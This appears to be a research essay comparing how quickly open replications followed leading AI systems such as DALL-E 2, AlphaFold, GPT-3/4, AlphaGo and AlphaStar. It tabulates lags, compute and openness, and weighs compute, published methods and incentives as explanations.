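OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. It published the method but did not release the weights. On 22 August the start-up Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, another image generator, which runs on a gaming graphics card.

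Stable Diffusion was hardly a copy, though, because it grew out of a method that university researchers in Germany had published in December 2021, four months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. The method works on a compressed version of each picture instead of on every pixel, which greatly reduces the computing needed for training. Stable Diffusion learned from a public collection of links to captioned pictures and used a text-reading network that OpenAI had released earlier. People judged the result by looking at the pictures, so the claim that it matched DALL-E 2 is weaker than any of the claims about Go.

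AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. In November 2020 it won CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind itself released the weights in July 2021, so the public could run the winning system about seven and a half months after the contest. But DeepMind did not release the training code and data, according to *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*.

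A group led from Columbia University filled that gap with OpenFold, whose trained weights came out in June 2022. *OpenProteinSet* reports a test on 90 contest targets, scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the predicted shape fits the measured one. OpenFold averaged 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenFold was not fully independent of AlphaFold 2. Training it entirely from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers used AlphaFold 2's weights to predict the shapes of 270,000 proteins and trained on those predictions as well as on measured structures.

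AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind published on 8 May 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, such as drugs. This time DeepMind released a detailed description without the code. It later gave the weights to researchers who registered, but Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* notes that companies are not allowed to use the program. This gave drug companies a strong reason to want a substitute.

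Boltz-1, the first substitute for AlphaFold 3 with open training code, arrived that November, a little over six months later. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025, *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*) first rebuilt AlphaFold 3 from DeepMind's description, then changed the steps that seemed to work badly. They trained on measured structures from a public database and, for most of the run, drew half of their examples from OpenFold's set of 270,000 predicted structures. If those predictions were made with AlphaFold 2's weights, about 39% of Boltz-1's training examples came from an earlier DeepMind model. Training AlphaFold 3 took about four times as much computing as training Boltz-1.

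Boltz-1 scored about as well as AlphaFold 3 on 541 recent structures and 66 from the contest. Both models often predicted physically impossible shapes, such as ones with overlapping atoms. About 43% of Boltz-1's best guesses passed all the physical checks, compared with 58% of AlphaFold 3's. Wohlwend and colleagues then added a step to Boltz-1 that steers each prediction away from these errors, which raised its share to 97%.

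Other researchers disagree about whether the open programs have caught up with AlphaFold 3. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* found that AlphaFold 3 generally beat Boltz-1 on the molecules that immune systems use to recognise invaders. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* ranks the newer Boltz-2 slightly below AlphaFold 3, whereas *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* ranks it higher, especially on antibodies. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium claimed competitive results for its rebuild of AlphaFold 3 on most kinds of molecule, but said antibodies remained difficult.

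### StarCraft had most of Go's advantages

In StarCraft II, two players build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. On 30 October 2019, DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level, the game's top league, with all three of the game's races. According to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), it ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players, but only when its training began with human games.

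A program can determine who won a game of StarCraft, and DeepMind published AlphaStar's method. With *StarCraft II* (2017), DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard, had also published a set of recorded human games and software for connecting programs to the game. AlphaStar's computing wasn't especially expensive. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that it cost about $3.2 million at cloud prices, close to Huang's estimate for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run.

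Copying AlphaStar was still hard. A strategy that beats one StarCraft opponent often loses to another, so a program that only plays itself can keep cycling through the same strategies. DeepMind therefore trained a league of 12 programs, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) describes how Tencent's researchers rebuilt this setup as closely as they could with 144 GPUs, which processed training data at a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, their main program settled within days on one of two early attacks.

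The researchers made more progress by training opponents that specialised in different strategies, writing some rules of the game into the program by hand, and limiting how far it could drift from its recent versions. After 57 days, the program won 35 of 36 games against four players from the top two leagues. But it played only one race on one map, and the researchers couldn't enter it in the official rankings without Blizzard's permission.

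The other candidate is the open program DI-star. In June 2022, the Chinese company SenseTime (2022) said that DI-star had matched top professionals after five weeks of training. The announcement gives no scores or opponents, so outsiders can't judge the claim.

### The cases side by side

| Leader's system | First credible open equivalent | Test | Lag in months | Training FLOP | Method published? | Training data public? | Can a program check success? | Could followers copy outputs? |
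|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | People compared pictures | 4.5 | 2 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes, for the follower | No | Hardly |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Boltz-1, November 2024 | 607 measured structures | 6 | 1 × 10²³ | Yes, without code | Mostly | Yes | AlphaFold 2's |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024; Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Benchmarks | 14–16 | 2 × 10²⁵ | No | No | Partly | Yes |
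| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | OpenFold, June 2022 | 90 contest targets | 19 | 6 × 10²¹ | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | Benchmarks | 23 | 3 × 10²³ | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 20 games against professionals | 26 | 4 × 10²² | Yes | Not needed after 2017 | Yes | Hardly |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | DI-star, June 2022 (disputed) | Company's claim | 31 | 6 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

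The FLOP figures are rough. Those for pictures and Go are for the follower's run. All except the two GPT figures are probably too high, because they assume that the chips ran at top speed.

No column in the table separates the fast cases from the slow ones. The two fastest followers had public data, but so did StarCraft's. DALL-E 2 spread fastest without an automatic way to check results, which the two slowest systems, both games, had in perfect form. GPT-4 is the only system in the table with a secret method, yet it spread faster than four systems with published methods. OpenAI also kept o1's method secret, but DeepSeek released a free model with similar maths scores 130 days after o1 was announced. Copying helped AlphaFold's followers and probably GPT-4's, but it wasn't necessary for a short lag.

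Computation does not predict the lag any better. Across the seven systems, the rank correlation between computation and lag is about 0.07, where 1 would mean that systems using more computation always spread more slowly. The correlation falls to −0.25 if TStarBot-X, which came after 13 months, counts as AlphaStar's equivalent.

Seven cases are very few, and they aren't independent, because DeepMind built four of the leading systems and OpenAI built the other three. Chess is closer to a repeat of Go than to an eighth case. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* describes how volunteers inspired by Leela Zero built a chess version that won a major computer chess cup in February 2019, 14 months after the AlphaZero paper.

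Successful replications are also easier to notice than missing ones. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, and more than seven years later no open program is widely credited with matching it. The case rarely appears in discussions of how fast AI spreads, perhaps because there is no replication to write about. Adding OpenAI Five, with a lag of more than 90 months, raises the median lag in the table from 19 months to 21, and other overlooked cases would raise it further.

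The choice of equivalent makes a larger difference:

| Leader's system | Most generous choice | Strictest choice |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion, 4.5 months | Same |
| AlphaFold 3 | Chai-1, a similar program with no public training code, 4 months | Equal on every kind of molecule, over 22 months |
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V2, 14 months | Llama 3.1, 16 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind's own release, 7.5 months | OpenFold, 19 months |
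| GPT-3 | OPT-175B, 23 months | Clearly better and free to download, over 29 months |
| AlphaGo | ELF OpenGo, 26 months | Same |
| AlphaStar | TStarBot-X, 13 months | None shown |

The median across the seven cases is 13 months with the generous choices and 22 to 26 months with the strict ones, so the same cases could be used to argue that AI spreads quickly or that it spreads slowly.

### What explains the differences?

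Cottier concludes that computing was the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3, followed by expertise. He estimates that a typical project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, and 31 times as much as it would have cost to collect GPT-3's raw text. He was 85% confident that, for two years, every publicly known model of this kind came from a company with more than $10 million that worked seriously on machine learning, or from a partnership with one.

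This seems to explain who could follow, but it explains much less about when the first follower arrived. GPT-4 took 67 times as much computation as GPT-3, yet its capabilities spread sooner.

*Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* instead attributes the slow start in Go to a shortage of expert games. StarCraft is evidence against this explanation, because Tencent's researchers had more than 300,000 human games and still couldn't make AlphaStar's method work at their scale.

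Published detail clearly helped in some cases. Boltz-1 began as a reconstruction of DeepMind's description, and its developers could compare their changes with the description's numbered steps. But the methods behind AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaStar were also public, and followers still took about two years or more. A paper can also matter because it shows that an approach is worth pursuing. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) quotes the researcher Toby Shevlane, who reported that some people thought GPT-3's paper was riskier than the model because it showed how much ability came from scale alone.

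*Drivers of large language model diffusion* also describes a "diffusion cascade", in which releases by others gradually supply what the leader withheld. Several GPT-3-like projects used Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free software for training large models across many chips. The fastest cases in the table fit this idea well. Stable Diffusion combined a published method, public data and one of OpenAI's networks, and Boltz-1 used data and code from OpenFold. StarCraft had public tools and game records, but in 2020 there was no strong open program to build on.

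Incentive fits more of the cases than any other explanation. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that most sped up its followers, ahead of donated computing and free software. He thinks DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but were held back because they didn't see how useful such a model would be. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. By 2023 ChatGPT had made the value obvious, so companies immediately started trying to match GPT-4. Drug companies wanted a model like AlphaFold 3 that they were allowed to use. By contrast, few people stood to make money from a StarCraft program, or from a Go program in 2016.

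The weakness of this explanation is that once a system has spread fast, it's easy to decide it must have been worth copying. Start dates are a less subjective check. Meta waited well over a year before starting to copy GPT-3, and Facebook did the same with Go. Each then finished within a few months, so most of the lag was time when they weren't trying. Part of the wait in Go was for a better method, since AlphaGo Zero's paper came out only a few months before Facebook began.

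Tencent's StarCraft project doesn't fit the Go pattern. The company was interested in games and had been building StarCraft programs before AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, so it didn't lack a reason to start. It had a published method but only a thirtieth of AlphaStar's processing speed, and the method failed until Tencent's researchers changed it. This is the clearest case in the table of limited computation holding back a follower that was already trying.
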